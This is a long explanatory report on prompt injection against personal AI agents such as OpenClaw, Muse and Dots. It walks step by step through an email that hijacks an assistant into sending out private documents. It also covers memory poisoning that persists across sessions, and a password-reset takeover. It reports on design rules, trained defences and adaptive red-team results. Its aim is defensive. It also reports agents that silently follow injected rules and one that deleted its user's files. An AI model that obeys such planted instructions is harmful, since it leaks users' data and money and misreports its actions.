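# Using AI agents that cannot be fully secured: how far the risk can be reduced

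## How an AI agent works and how it can be hijacked

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so that it can read data and take actions over many steps without a person ordering each one. Personal agents answer email, book travel and buy things for their users. They are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which text that the agent reads makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. The attacker doesn't need a password, only a way to put the text where the agent will read it, such as in an email or on a web page. Developers have known about this weakness since 2022. No known method removes it from the underlying model, but developers can influence how often attacks succeed and how much harm a successful attack does to the user.

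### From language model to agent

A language model is a program that computes which token is likely to come next in a piece of text, where a token is a word or part of one. It produces whole sentences by repeatedly adding a token and running again on the longer text. Developers train the model on very large amounts of writing and then on examples of helpful behaviour, so that the likely continuation of a question is a useful answer. On its own, a model can only produce text, so it cannot open a mailbox or move money.

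Tools let a model do more than produce text. The developer describes each available tool, and the format for requesting it, at the top of the model's input. One tool might search the inbox for a given phrase. When the model's output contains a request in that format (a tool call), an ordinary program around the model, called the harness, carries it out. The harness holds the passwords and connects to the mail server or the payment company. It then adds the result to the text and runs the model again.

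This arrangement becomes an agent when it runs in a loop. In each round, the model processes the text so far and outputs a choice of action, and the harness performs the action and adds the result to the text for the next round. The loop stops when the model outputs a final answer and no tool call.

An email assistant might be able to read its user's inbox, keep notes from one day to the next, send messages, and pay by card. In its simplest form, it asks for no confirmation and has no spending limit. The user types a request to pay the plumber's bill. The model outputs a search for the word "plumber", and the harness runs the search and pastes in three emails. The model then outputs a payment call with the amount and the payment link from the newest invoice, and the harness charges the card and pastes in the receipt. In the next round, the model saves a note that the bill is settled, and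 in the last it writes a line to the user. The user's one sentence led to three actions, and the user didn't choose the details of any of them. By the end, a single stretch of text contains words from the developer, the user, the plumber, the payment company and anyone else whose email matched the search.

### The agents now in use

The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released the first version of OpenClaw in November 2025, under another name. It is free, open-source software that runs on the user's own computer, sends its text to an outside model such as Claude or GPT, and takes instructions through messaging apps such as Signal and Telegram. Users extend it with "skills", folders of written instructions that explain how to do a task and which tools to call. Because anyone can copy the program, its users are hard to count reliably. By early March 2026 it had 247,000 stars on the code-hosting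 site GitHub, but stars are bookmarks, and people can star a program without installing it. Version 2.0, released in August 2026, made OpenClaw easier to install, but its sandbox, an isolated environment for running untrusted code, is still off by default.

Two large companies brought the same idea to people who would never install such a program. In September, Meta launched Muse in the United States, an agent that people message in its own app or in WhatsApp and that is free for most uses (Meta, 2026). Muse can open a browser, fill out forms, negotiate a price and pay. It remembers details a user mentioned once and keeps working after the user closes the app. It returns to the user when it needs approval to send an email or make a purchase.

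OpenAI followed later that month with Dots, agents built into ChatGPT. They can browse, send email and buy things, depending on which accounts the user connects (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a Dot that notices a price cut on a television the user bought weeks earlier, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. Dots can also sign in to websites with stored passwords (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*). TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* reported that at launch each Dot had its own cloud computer and ran on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model. OpenAI has since begun routing tasks among several models to save computing power (Forlini, 2026), so the model that reads a stranger's email may not be the company's strongest.

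Dots first required a $100-a-month plan, but on 2 December 2026 OpenAI opened them to subscribers who pay $20. OpenAI does not appear to have published a user count. CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reported that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up Muse accounts in the first month and a half. The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*, which drew on internal data from some weeks after launch, reported that more than 3 million people typed at least one request a week. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that about a quarter of the people who had created a Muse used it daily, which would be about 2.5 million. He named connecting it to email and calendars among the popular uses, as Сизов (2026) reported in Ukrainian in *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів*. All these Muse figures predate its British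 launch, which Hutchinson (2026) covered in late November in *Meta expands Muse to the U.K.*

### A hijacking, step by step

Conversations with early chatbots involved two parties, a user and a model. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* defines prompt injection as a third party slipping instructions into the text the model is working on. The injection is "indirect" when the instructions are in material that the agent fetches. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives a simple example in which a recruiter uses a model to score CVs, and one candidate's CV contains hidden text ordering the model to approve it.

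To hijack the email assistant, the attacker first sends an email to the user's ordinary address. Most of the email is about some plausible piece of business. In one passage, the attacker addresses the assistant and asks it to find a certain kind of document in the mailbox and send it to an address the attacker controls. The attacker presents this task as part of the same business and as already permitted. Nothing happens when the email arrives.

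The next morning the user asks the assistant to go through the new mail and deal with anything urgent. The harness fetches the messages, including the attacker's, and pastes them into the text. The model must now continue a text that contains requests from both the user and the attacker. Often it does not follow the attacker's requests, but sometimes it outputs a tool call that searches for the document. The harness runs that search with the user's credentials, as it would any other, and pastes in the result. In the next round the model outputs a message with the document attached, and the harness sends it. Security specialists call this transfer of private data to an attacker "exfiltration". The loop then continues with the rest of the mail, and the summary the user reads at the end may not mention what happened.

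The attacker could also use the assistant's other abilities to pursue other goals. A payment call could send money. A note could do damage more slowly, because the harness will paste it into the text on later days, when the email is no longer there.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces a real attack on ChatGPT that outside researchers had reported the year before. The email looked like a colleague's follow-up on a restructuring. It asked for an employee's name and address to be sent to a destination the attacker controlled, which it described as a compliance system. In testing, the attack worked half the time when the user had asked for thorough research on the day's emails. The test covered one email, one request and one older system, so it is weak evidence about current products, but it shows that an attack can succeed without any technical trick.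 OpenAI also advises users against very broad orders to review the mail and do whatever is necessary, because hidden instructions can more easily mislead a model with such wide latitude.

### Why the model cannot tell an order from a document

Programmers who meet prompt injection for the first time tend to think of SQL injection, a much older attack on websites. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. A carelessly written shop website might look up customers by name by pasting whatever a visitor types into an SQL query. This works when the visitor types a name, but if they type a closing quotation mark and then another SQL command, the database executes that command because it receives one string and parses all of it as SQL.

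Parameterised queries prevent this. The program sends the command with an empty slot for the name, and sends the visitor's text separately. The database fixes the structure of the command before it handles the text, so the text can only fill the slot. If a visitor types SQL into the form, the database searches for a customer with that text as their name. The protection does not depend on recognising an attack, so an attacker cannot get around it with clever phrasing.

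A language model has no such slot. David C writes that inside it there is "only ever 'next token'". Developers add labels to mark where the user's words and a fetched email each begin, and they train models to give the user's words more weight. But the labels are tokens in the same sequence as everything else, and the training makes some continuations more likely without ruling any out. Filtering for known attack phrases also fails, because an instruction can be reworded in endless ways.

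A developer also couldn't simply stop the email from influencing the output. An assistant that summarises a message, or pays the invoice inside it, is useful because the message shapes what it does next. The plumber's invoice determined the amount of a payment, as the user wanted. The assistant picks up a request to forward a file through the same computation that picks up a due date.

David C says that SQL injection peaked around 2010 and became rare after a decade of breaches led to better defaults. He fears that prompt injection will follow the same path. The comparison may be too hopeful, because website owners were slow to adopt a fix that already existed, while agent developers have no equivalent fix. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI has called a full solution unlikely.

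### Confused deputies and honest mistakes

David C prefers to class prompt injection as a confused deputy problem, in which someone tricks a program into using privileges that they themselves lack. In the textbook case, a compiler has permission to write to a company's billing file and also lets any user choose the file where it saves its output. If a user names the billing file, the compiler overwrites it, even though the user could not have changed that file directly. Programmers can fix the compiler by making it check the user's own permissions before it writes.

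The email assistant is a deputy in the same position. It can use the user's mailbox and card, which the stranger cannot. The problem is harder to fix here because a bare tool call does not record whose words produced it, so a payment the user wanted reaches the harness in the same form as one an attacker wanted. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" and says designers should assume that the confusion will sometimes happen.

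OpenAI gives much the same advice, comparing an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds and hears made-up stories all day. A sensible employer trains the worker and also has the refund system limit the amounts. Unlike David C, OpenAI expects a maximally intelligent model to resist manipulation better than a human worker would, but it still recommends the limits.

An agent can also do damage without an attacker. Hed Kovetz, a cybersecurity expert interviewed in CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?*, distinguishes the danger that agents "could be taken advantage of" from the danger that they could go beyond what their users told them to do. Misunderstanding a request belongs to the second category. The Straits Times' *Your own personal AI agent. What could possibly go wrong?* (2026) points out that a chatbot's bad recommendation is easy to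 ignore, but an assistant that misreads a request may have spent the money before its user notices. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that Summer Yue of Meta lost files to her own OpenClaw agent through this kind of misunderstanding.

Mistakes arise from the tasks that users set, so a developer can estimate how often an agent makes them by testing it on a large sample of ordinary tasks. Those tests don't show how easily the agent can be hijacked, because an attacker looks for wording that works, aims it at the most valuable thing within reach and tries again if it fails. An agent that errs once in a thousand ordinary tasks might still be hijacked by a well-made email on most attempts. Limits on access help against both dangers. For example, a low limit on a payment card caps the loss from either a mistake or a theft.

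### Three meanings of "safe"

People who argue over whether such an agent is safe often mean different things by the word.

Security can mean a guarantee that some class of harm cannot occur. Parameterised queries come close to this for SQL injection. For agents, the available guarantees are narrow. OpenAI describes a safeguard that aims to prevent one form of leak, in which an agent requests a web address containing private data and the site's owner can read the data from the request. OpenAI adds that the safeguard does not make a page's content trustworthy or free of harmful instructions.

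"Safe" can also mean that harm is possible but unlikely enough that people accept the risk, as with medicines or air travel. The risk depends on the number of attempts as well as the success rate. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With a success rate of 1% and a hundred attempts, that chance is about 63%. Real attempts are not independent. A hundred copies of one email may all fail together, while an attacker who learns from each failure will do better than the formula suggests. For a provider, attempts also add up across accounts. If attackers tried once against each of 10 million accounts and succeeded one time in a thousand, they would hijack 10,000 agents, even though each user's risk was only 0.1%.

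The remaining meaning is a bounded loss, where the damage stays under a known limit even if the attacker gains full control of the agent. It does not limit how often attacks succeed. If the email assistant has a prepaid card with $50 on it, an attacker can take at most $50 through the card, however easily the model is tricked. The harm from access to the mailbox has no comparable limit, because nobody can recall a private letter once a stranger has a copy. David C describes the impact of an injection as the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

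A single product can mix all three. Meta introduces Muse as "secure" and lists several protections. Muse uses stored passwords without seeing them, so if the storage works as Meta describes, the agent cannot disclose a password, though it could still misuse the account that the password opens. Muse also requests approval before sending an email, which makes harm less likely, by an amount that depends on how carefully the user reads the request. For payments, Muse can use a single-use card number, which keeps the real card details from the seller but does not by itself cap the price of the purchase.

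## Which combinations of access allow serious harm

An attacker who hijacks an agent can use its tools. If the agent has no access to the user's mailbox, the attacker can't read the user's mail through it, and if the agent can't contact the outside world, the attacker can't collect what the agent finds. The harm therefore depends on which kinds of access the agent has at the same time. Two rules, one from an independent programmer and one from Meta, identify the combinations to avoid.

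### The lethal trifecta

The programmer Simon Willison calls the combination of private data, untrusted content and external communication in one agent the "lethal trifecta" (*The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, 2025). Untrusted content is any text or image that an attacker could have created, and the attacker can use it to instruct the model. Access to private data gives the attacker something to steal, and external communication is any means by which the agent can send them that data.

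An attacker can steal data through an agent only if the attacker's instructions can reach the agent, the agent can read the data, and the data can be sent out. Removing any one of these conditions blocks the theft even if the model obeys every instruction it reads, so the developer doesn't have to estimate how often attackers can fool the model.

The removal has to be complete, though, and external communication takes many forms. Willison counts any web request, even one that loads an image, and any link the user might click as external communication, because a web address can contain stolen data. *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"* (Willison, 2026), a running collection of blog posts, describes a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork. The agent could email its own user without approval, and those messages could include images stored on an attacker's server, so opening one could leak data to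 the attacker.

One tool can also provide the whole trifecta. GitHub's official connector let agents read public issues (bug reports that anyone can file), read private code, and publish proposed changes. An attacker could therefore expose private code just by filing an issue with instructions in it.

### Taking one element away from the email assistant

The email assistant from the previous section reads the inbox, keeps notes, sends messages and pays by card, so it has the full trifecta.

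Removing the assistant's access to private data would mean taking away the mailbox, because the same inbox holds strangers' messages and the user's own correspondence. The user could instead give the assistant a separate, empty mailbox and forward individual messages to it. A hijacker could then steal only the forwarded messages. The assistant could still check whether the plumber's invoice adds up, but it couldn't find the invoice by itself or compare it with the quote from March.

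To remove untrusted content, the user would let the assistant open mail only from people they trust and would stop it from browsing the web. It could still pay a regular plumber on the list, but it couldn't look for a cheaper one. It would also miss a new client's enquiry or a notice from an unfamiliar courier. Sorting mail from people the user doesn't know is a large part of such an assistant's job.

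Without external communication, the assistant could read everything, summarise it and draft replies, but the user would have to send them. It couldn't open links. It also couldn't use the card freely, since a payment to an attacker's account could carry data in its reference field. Willison considers external communication by far the easiest element to restrict without making the system much less useful, and ordinary software can enforce the restriction. His view is convincing for an assistant that mostly summarises, but a user who wants their mail answered and their shopping done would lose most of what they wanted.

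Blocking data theft also leaves other attacks possible. An assistant that cannot send anything may still be able to delete every message from the user's landlord.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published that October, deals with this wider set of harms. Meta lists three properties that an agent can have:

- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
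- It can change state or communicate externally.

"Changing state" means altering something, for instance by deleting a file or moving money. An agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session, a stretch of work that starts with a fresh text. If a task needs all three, the agent should not act autonomously but be supervised, through human approval or "another reliable means of validation". Meta intends the rule to apply until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection.

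Meta adds the third property to the trifecta. If an attacker's email causes the assistant to delete files or pay a false invoice, no private data has to leave, so the trifecta doesn't describe the attack. An assistant that can read strangers' mail and delete messages, but cannot send anything, is protected against data theft but still has all three of Meta's properties. Willison (2025) welcomed the addition for this reason in *New prompt injection papers*.

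Meta describes safeguards for several hypothetical agents. A travel assistant searches the web and holds the user's personal details, so a person confirms every booking, and the assistant may not visit web addresses it has constructed. A research assistant browses freely and fills out forms, so it runs in an isolated browser that is not signed in to any of the user's accounts. A coding agent can change a company's live systems, so filters block text from anyone the company does not trust.

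An agent's access can also change partway through a session. It might start with internet access and no private data, then lose its outside connection before it opens the private files. The connection has to stay off for the rest of the session, because the agent may already have read an injected instruction and could follow it by sending out the private data. The email assistant could look up plumbers' reviews and then read the user's old invoices, but it couldn't book a plumber after that.

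Meta counts the travel assistant as having only two properties because a person confirms what it does. The rule therefore depends heavily on how well people check an agent's actions, and Meta acknowledges that a user might confirm a warning blindly. Meta also warns that the rule does not protect against an agent's own mistakes, and says developers should still apply least privilege, giving a program only the access its task requires.

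### The dispute over "safe" pairs

Meta's original diagram labelled each pair of properties "safe". Willison objected that one pair, untrusted input and the power to change state, can cause harm even without access to private systems or sensitive data. He added that an exception for this pair would spoil the simplicity of the rule.

Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that "sensitive" was meant to cover any system that matters, whether or not it holds private data. An agent without sensitive access could change things freely, but only in places such as a closed test environment. Meta also replaced "safe" with "lower risk" in the diagram.

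The reply answers the objection but makes the rule harder to use. A payment card holds little private data, but on Ayzenberg's reading it is a sensitive system, and using it changes state. An agent that can browse the web and make payments therefore has all three properties, even if it has never read the user's email. To count the properties correctly, a developer must work out what damage each tool could do. Ayzenberg was speaking of harm to the agent's own user, but an agent in the "lower risk" area could still send spam to strangers, a threat that Meta says the rule does not address.

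An agent can also harm the user through its answers, even if it cannot pay or send anything. For example, if a summary gives an attacker's bank details as those of the user's plumber, the user may pay the attacker. Meta treats misinformation in a response as a lower-consequence result of prompt injection, which seems too mild for cases like this.

### Memory carries an injection into later sessions

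The Rule of Two applies to the properties an agent has within one session, but persistent memory weakens the separation between sessions. Suppose the assistant reads an attacker's email on Monday and saves a note based on it. On Friday it handles only messages from trusted people, but the harness pastes in Monday's note, so the session still contains untrusted input. The memory is also a store of private data, as Willison points out about Claude's record of past conversations.

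*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email that falsely says the user prefers to have outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, while one that saves the preference might leak every invoice from then on.

The researchers added an attacker's text to a single tool result, then gave the agent ordinary tasks in new sessions. They tested five memory systems with GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model. In 15–46% of runs, depending on the memory system, the agent did what the attacker wanted in at least one later session. When the researchers tuned the text to each system, the range rose to 30–71%. The injection was less effective when the memory already held about 50 earlier conversations. It then had no effect on later sessions with one system, but still had an effect in 45% of runs with the most affected system.

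Deleting the original note may not be enough, because the agent can save a record of having followed the instruction, and that record repeats it. Yang and colleagues found that when injected material from the untuned text resurfaced in later sessions, some or all of it came from newer entries in 18–40% of those sessions.

The user may not notice anything wrong. In an example from *MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), an imported note tells an agent to name a different company as the recipient in future expense summaries. The agent saves this rule before someone removes the note, and its next summary is complete and tidy but names the wrong company. *MemHarmBench* tested OpenClaw and the coding agent Claude Code, each with two older models. Agents that had saved a rule from outside content followed it in 59–76% of later tasks. In about 56% of cases, they followed it while finishing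 the task and showing no sign of trouble. These figures exclude cases where the agent saved nothing, and the first task explicitly asked the agent to adopt a working convention, so the figures don't measure how likely an unexpected email would be to succeed.

Models differ widely in how often they save a false memory. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, hid text in documents to make assistants store invented facts about their users. When the facts were meant to change what an agent would do, GPT-5.5 stored them in 91.5% of attempts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6.5%. Across six models, the success rate of the full attack, from document to harmful action, ranged from 3% to 66% when the later task was related to the false memory and was at most 5% when it was unrelated. An attacker who can guess what the user will ask for therefore has a large advantage.

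Pulipaka and colleagues also tried telling the models not to save memories from outside content. Their most carefully tuned instructions cut storage of false memories about preferences and beliefs to about 6% or less on every model. When they rewrote the attack with knowledge of the defence, the rate went back up to 65% on Kimi K2.6 but stayed at zero on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Time gives only modest protection against malicious instructions saved in an agent's memory. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, obedience to a saved rule fell after four unrelated sessions from 70% to 60% with one model and from 62.5% to 50% with another. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) reports no general decline after many harmless interactions. Users of Muse can tell it to forget specific things, but to remove a false memory they would first have to know it was there.

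### Add-ons and connected accounts

An agent's access also grows whenever its user adds a tool. An add-on such as an OpenClaw skill brings in outside instructions, and sometimes code, that run with the agent's existing privileges. Li, Li and Li (2026) argue in *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* that each integration makes it harder to work out what the agent is authorised to do. Some add-ons are malicious from the start, but a legitimate one can also complete the trifecta, for example when a user adds a web search tool to an agent that could previously only read private files.

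*Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists the combination of browser and file tools as a separate attack scenario. The browser can bring in an instruction to fetch a document, and the agent can then fetch it with the file tool. A user who considered each tool separately might see nothing wrong with either.

The number of routes for data theft grows faster than the number of connected accounts. Suppose that each account can receive text from strangers, hold private data and send something out. One account gives one route. With three accounts, an attacker's instruction could arrive through any of them, and the agent could then take data from any of them and send it out through any of them, which makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 routes. Many of these would be impractical, but a user who approved three connections is unlikely to have considered the 24 routes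 that involve more than one account. Trend Micro's *Viral AI, Invisible Risks* also warns that one manipulation could spread across connected services.

A person who connects only their email to an assistant may expose every account whose password they can reset by email. In an attack that Willison imagines, the attacker sends an email telling the assistant to forward the user's password-reset messages and then delete them.

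### Where the rules are hard to apply

Both rules require someone to decide which content is untrusted, and the sender's name is a poor guide. A friend's message may quote a stranger's, or an attacker may have taken over the friend's account. The user's own documents may contain text copied from the web. Willison's definition covers any way for an attacker's text to reach the model, so very little in an ordinary mailbox counts as trusted. The filter on Meta's imaginary coding agent relies on records of who wrote each piece of data, which a company may keep but a household rarely does.

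The rules also treat each property as either present or absent. Access to a $50 prepaid card and access to someone's life savings both count as sensitive. If the card is the only sensitive thing an agent can reach, breaking the rule may cost its user very little.

A general personal assistant is the most difficult case because it has all the listed properties by design. People want it to deal with strangers and act on their behalf, and it needs to know their affairs to do this well. SiliconANGLE reports that Muse needs to connect to email, calendars, and financial, health and smart-home apps. Since Muse can also browse, send messages and make payments, Meta's own rule implies that it should not act without supervision.

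The user provides part of that supervision by answering Muse's requests for approval. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) also describes a separate agent called Sentinel, which must approve anything that Muse sends to the internet and asks the user when needed. In its 2025 post, Meta said that background tasks would be hard to fit into the Rule of Two, because asking a person could be disruptive or ineffective, and that it would study oversight agents for such tasks. Muse now does background work, and when the user doesn't review an action, Muse complies with the rule only if Sentinel is a reliable check.

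Users can limit Muse's access, for instance by letting it read mail but not send any. Data could still leave through the browser, so this setting alone doesn't break up the trifecta. OpenClaw leaves even more to its users. Trend Micro found that it did not require approval for individual actions, so a user could give it every kind of access on Meta's list and let it run unsupervised.

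## Training models to resist hijacking, and how far attack rates have fallen

A general assistant such as Muse or Dots needs nearly every kind of access that the two rules warn about, so its user's safety depends partly on how often the underlying model follows instructions in a stranger's text. Developers have greatly reduced that rate since 2025, at least for the attacks in their tests. How much this protects a user depends on who is attacking and how many times they can try.

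### Three defences at the level of the model

The most direct defence is to train the model to rank instructions by source. The developer's instructions rank highest, followed by the user's, and the model should not follow any instructions in tool results. Training uses many examples in which a fetched document contains an instruction, and adjusts the model to make it more likely to continue with the user's task. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that hardening its Gemini models against injected instructions lowered the success rate of attacks without significantly affecting normal tasks, but added that "no model is completely immune".

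Another defence is to mark untrusted text. The harness puts tags around an email, or alters it in some regular way, before adding it to the model's input, and the developer instructs the model not to follow orders in marked text. A related method, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the email so that the attacker's words don't come last in the input. These methods are cheap because they don't require retraining the model.

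A detector is a separate program, usually a smaller model trained on harmless text and known attacks. It scores each piece of fetched text, and the harness blocks high-scoring text or warns the main model about it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a check that adds a warning to the model's input when fetched text looks like an attempted hijacking. The developer chooses the score that triggers a block or warning. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also more legitimate messages, since a landlord's real email may also ask for a document.

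### Whether the flaw is permanent

In his post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C describes all three defences as attempts to add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that has none. He concludes that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated" the way SQL injection can be. He warns buyers to be wary of any product that claims to stop it, and says a language model may be the wrong choice for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

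Nobody can guarantee a model's behaviour, because nothing inside the model enforces a boundary. But the lack of a guarantee doesn't imply a minimum success rate for attacks. The model might obey one injected instruction in ten, or one in ten billion.

Researchers have tried to turn the argument into mathematics. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, consider an observer who has only the model's internal representation of a piece of text and must guess whether the text came from a trusted source. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

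½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two sets of representations are. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap, so any overlap leaves some error. Overlap is certain at the model's input, where the word "the" has the same representation whoever wrote it. The paper also shows that untrusted text enters the computation that decides on tool calls. It concludes that no mechanism working only inside this shared computation can guarantee that those decisions never change with the way an attacker encodes a text.

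The theorem rules out a guarantee but sets no minimum error rate. The observer is wrong 5% of the time if TV is 0.9, but only once in a million times if TV is 0.999998. The paper assumes, rather than derives, an overlap in the deeper representations on which the model's decisions depend. The last step of the proof is that finite training cannot certify a model's behaviour over infinitely many encodings, but a model can behave well without being certified. Pant and colleagues say that their result does not make all defences equally ineffective, and they exclude systems in which a separate program authorises the tool calls.

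*The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) proves a narrower result about wrappers, programs that rewrite a prompt before the model processes it. A wrapper cannot simultaneously be continuous (similar prompts get similar rewrites), leave safe prompts unchanged, and make every output safe. Suppose that every prompt has a danger score and counts as safe below some threshold. The wrapper leaves all safe prompts unchanged, including a series of them that gets closer and closer to a prompt exactly on the threshold. Because the wrapper is continuous, it must also leave that final prompt unchanged, even though a prompt on the threshold is not safe.

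The proof checker Lean has verified this argument, but it shows only that a borderline prompt gets through. To show that clearly dangerous prompts also survive, Bhatt and colleagues must also assume that danger rises near the threshold faster than the wrapper can reduce it. The argument also covers little of what developers do. The theorem doesn't apply to a detector that blocks some prompts outright, because such a detector is not continuous, and the paper excludes training and changes to the model's architecture.

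Neither theorem, then, sets a minimum success rate for attacks, and no theorem appears to set a maximum for any model in use. The evidence that models have become hard to hijack comes from tests, which can only show that the attackers who took part failed.

### Twelve defences and attackers who adapt

In October 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) showed how misleading such tests could be. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, took twelve published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero, and attacked each one again. Ten of the defences dealt with prompt injection and the other two mainly with jailbreaks, in which it is the user who tries to get round the model's rules.

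Many of the original tests used a fixed list of attack texts, often written before the defence existed. Others used general-purpose attack programs without adjusting them to the defence. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks, which work in a loop. A program proposes attack texts, tries them on the defended model, scores how close each came to succeeding and uses the best as the starting point for the next batch. In one version a language model rewrote the texts, and in another the attacking model was trained on its own successes. The researchers also ran an online contest with more than 500 human participants.

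Marking and sandwiching had held the attack success rate to as little as 1% on a standard set of agent tasks, but the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Attacks always succeeded against StruQ, which also relies on training. Of four detectors, three let through more than 90% of attacks and the fourth let through 71%.

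MELON, one of the cleverer defences, runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless dummy task. If the same tool call appears in both runs, it probably came from the fetched text rather than the user, so MELON flags it. The search for attacks still succeeded in 76% of cases when it was given no information about how MELON worked, and in 95% when it was given full details.

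Unlike a stranger sending email, these attackers had plenty of computing power and, when attacking a detector, saw its confidence score after each try. The study also tested only the models of 2025, and it used different tasks for different defences, so its rates can't be used to rank the defences. Its lasting lesson is that a defence that stops a fixed list of attacks may stop almost none of the attacks written specifically to beat it. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers.

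On a selection of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human contestants collectively succeeded in all of them.

### How far the measured rates have fallen

Much of the public evidence since then comes from Gray Swan, a security company that pays people to attack AI models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a competition in which 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models and succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3%. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some strategies worked across several families of models and 21 of the 41 types of attack goal, but 95 attacks that succeeded against the open model Qwen failed against every closed model.

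Opus 4.5 did much worse on a Gray Swan benchmark of attacks that The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* calls "very strong". Attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. The single-attempt rate is more than nine times the 0.5% measured in the competition, probably because the competition's total includes many weak attempts. An attack success rate means little unless the reader knows how strong the attacks were and how many attempts each attacker had.

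Comparisons within a single test are more reliable, and they show real progress. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that on a Gray Swan test allowing 15 attempts, the attack success rate fell from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. Anthropic's tests of Opus 5 as a browser agent found no successful attacks in 129 scenarios. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, a Google DeepMind study by Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), reports that fewer than 1% of the attacks collected from Gray Swan's contests succeed against recent Gemini models and some Claude models.

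Progress has been uneven across tasks. In Anthropic's February 2026 figures for Claude Opus 4.6, none of 200 attempts succeeded in a restricted coding environment. VentureBeat reported that when the same model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, attackers had got through in 78.6% of cases, or 57.1% with extra safeguards on. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes a similar gap, with few failures when attacks came directly through chat and more when they came through tools and outside content. GPT-5.6 is a generation older than GPT-6 Astra, the model Dots launched with.

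Attack success also depends on the attacker's goal. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested models that turn technical documents into compliance records. Against Claude Sonnet 5, attacks succeeded 10.7% of the time on average. Attempts to override the model's instructions never worked and attempts to extract data worked 2% of the time, so some other types of attack must have succeeded much more often than average.

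Training on more attacks does not reliably help agents resist hijacking. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports a case in which it left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large set of attacks may be one attack repeated many times.

Gray Swan has run its competition repeatedly, and Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds up to August 2026. In October Gray Swan opened its largest contest so far, with $300,000 in prizes and new scenarios each week until 2 November, but it does not appear to have published the results. Its chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn (*AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, 2026) that attacking agents now takes much more technical skill than fooling a chatbot did, and that fewer people are both able and willing to do it. A low attack success rate in a public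 contest may therefore partly reflect a shortage of good attackers.

### No successes in 720 attempts

Anthropic commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, in the versions that were public on 17 July 2026. Trajectory Labs kept its 72 scenarios secret from Anthropic and ran each one ten times. Outside the test, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as a leak of sensitive data or financial fraud.

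Claude Code ran in auto mode, where an automated check, rather than the user, reviews the agent's actions. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 42 of 720 attempts (5.83%) succeeded in Codex's comparable mode, Auto-review, and 137 of 720 (19.03%) succeeded in Full Access mode, which has no such check.

Most of the Claude models' resistance came from the models themselves rather than from auto mode. With auto mode off and no other safeguards, attacks succeeded an average of 0.09% of the time, or about twice in total if each of the three models faced all 720 attempts.

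The comparison between the companies is less certain than it looks from the numbers. The attacks were optimised against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so every model in the results faced attacks it had not met before, as Anthropic points out. But Anthropic could have trained its later models to avoid the weaknesses of Opus 4.7, which would make these attacks unusually weak against them. If the newer Claude models instead share weaknesses with Opus 4.7, the attacks could be unusually strong against them. Trajectory Labs also connected both agents to the browser through its own software, so the test left out the safeguards in the two companies' browser extensions. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review before Anthropic published the results.

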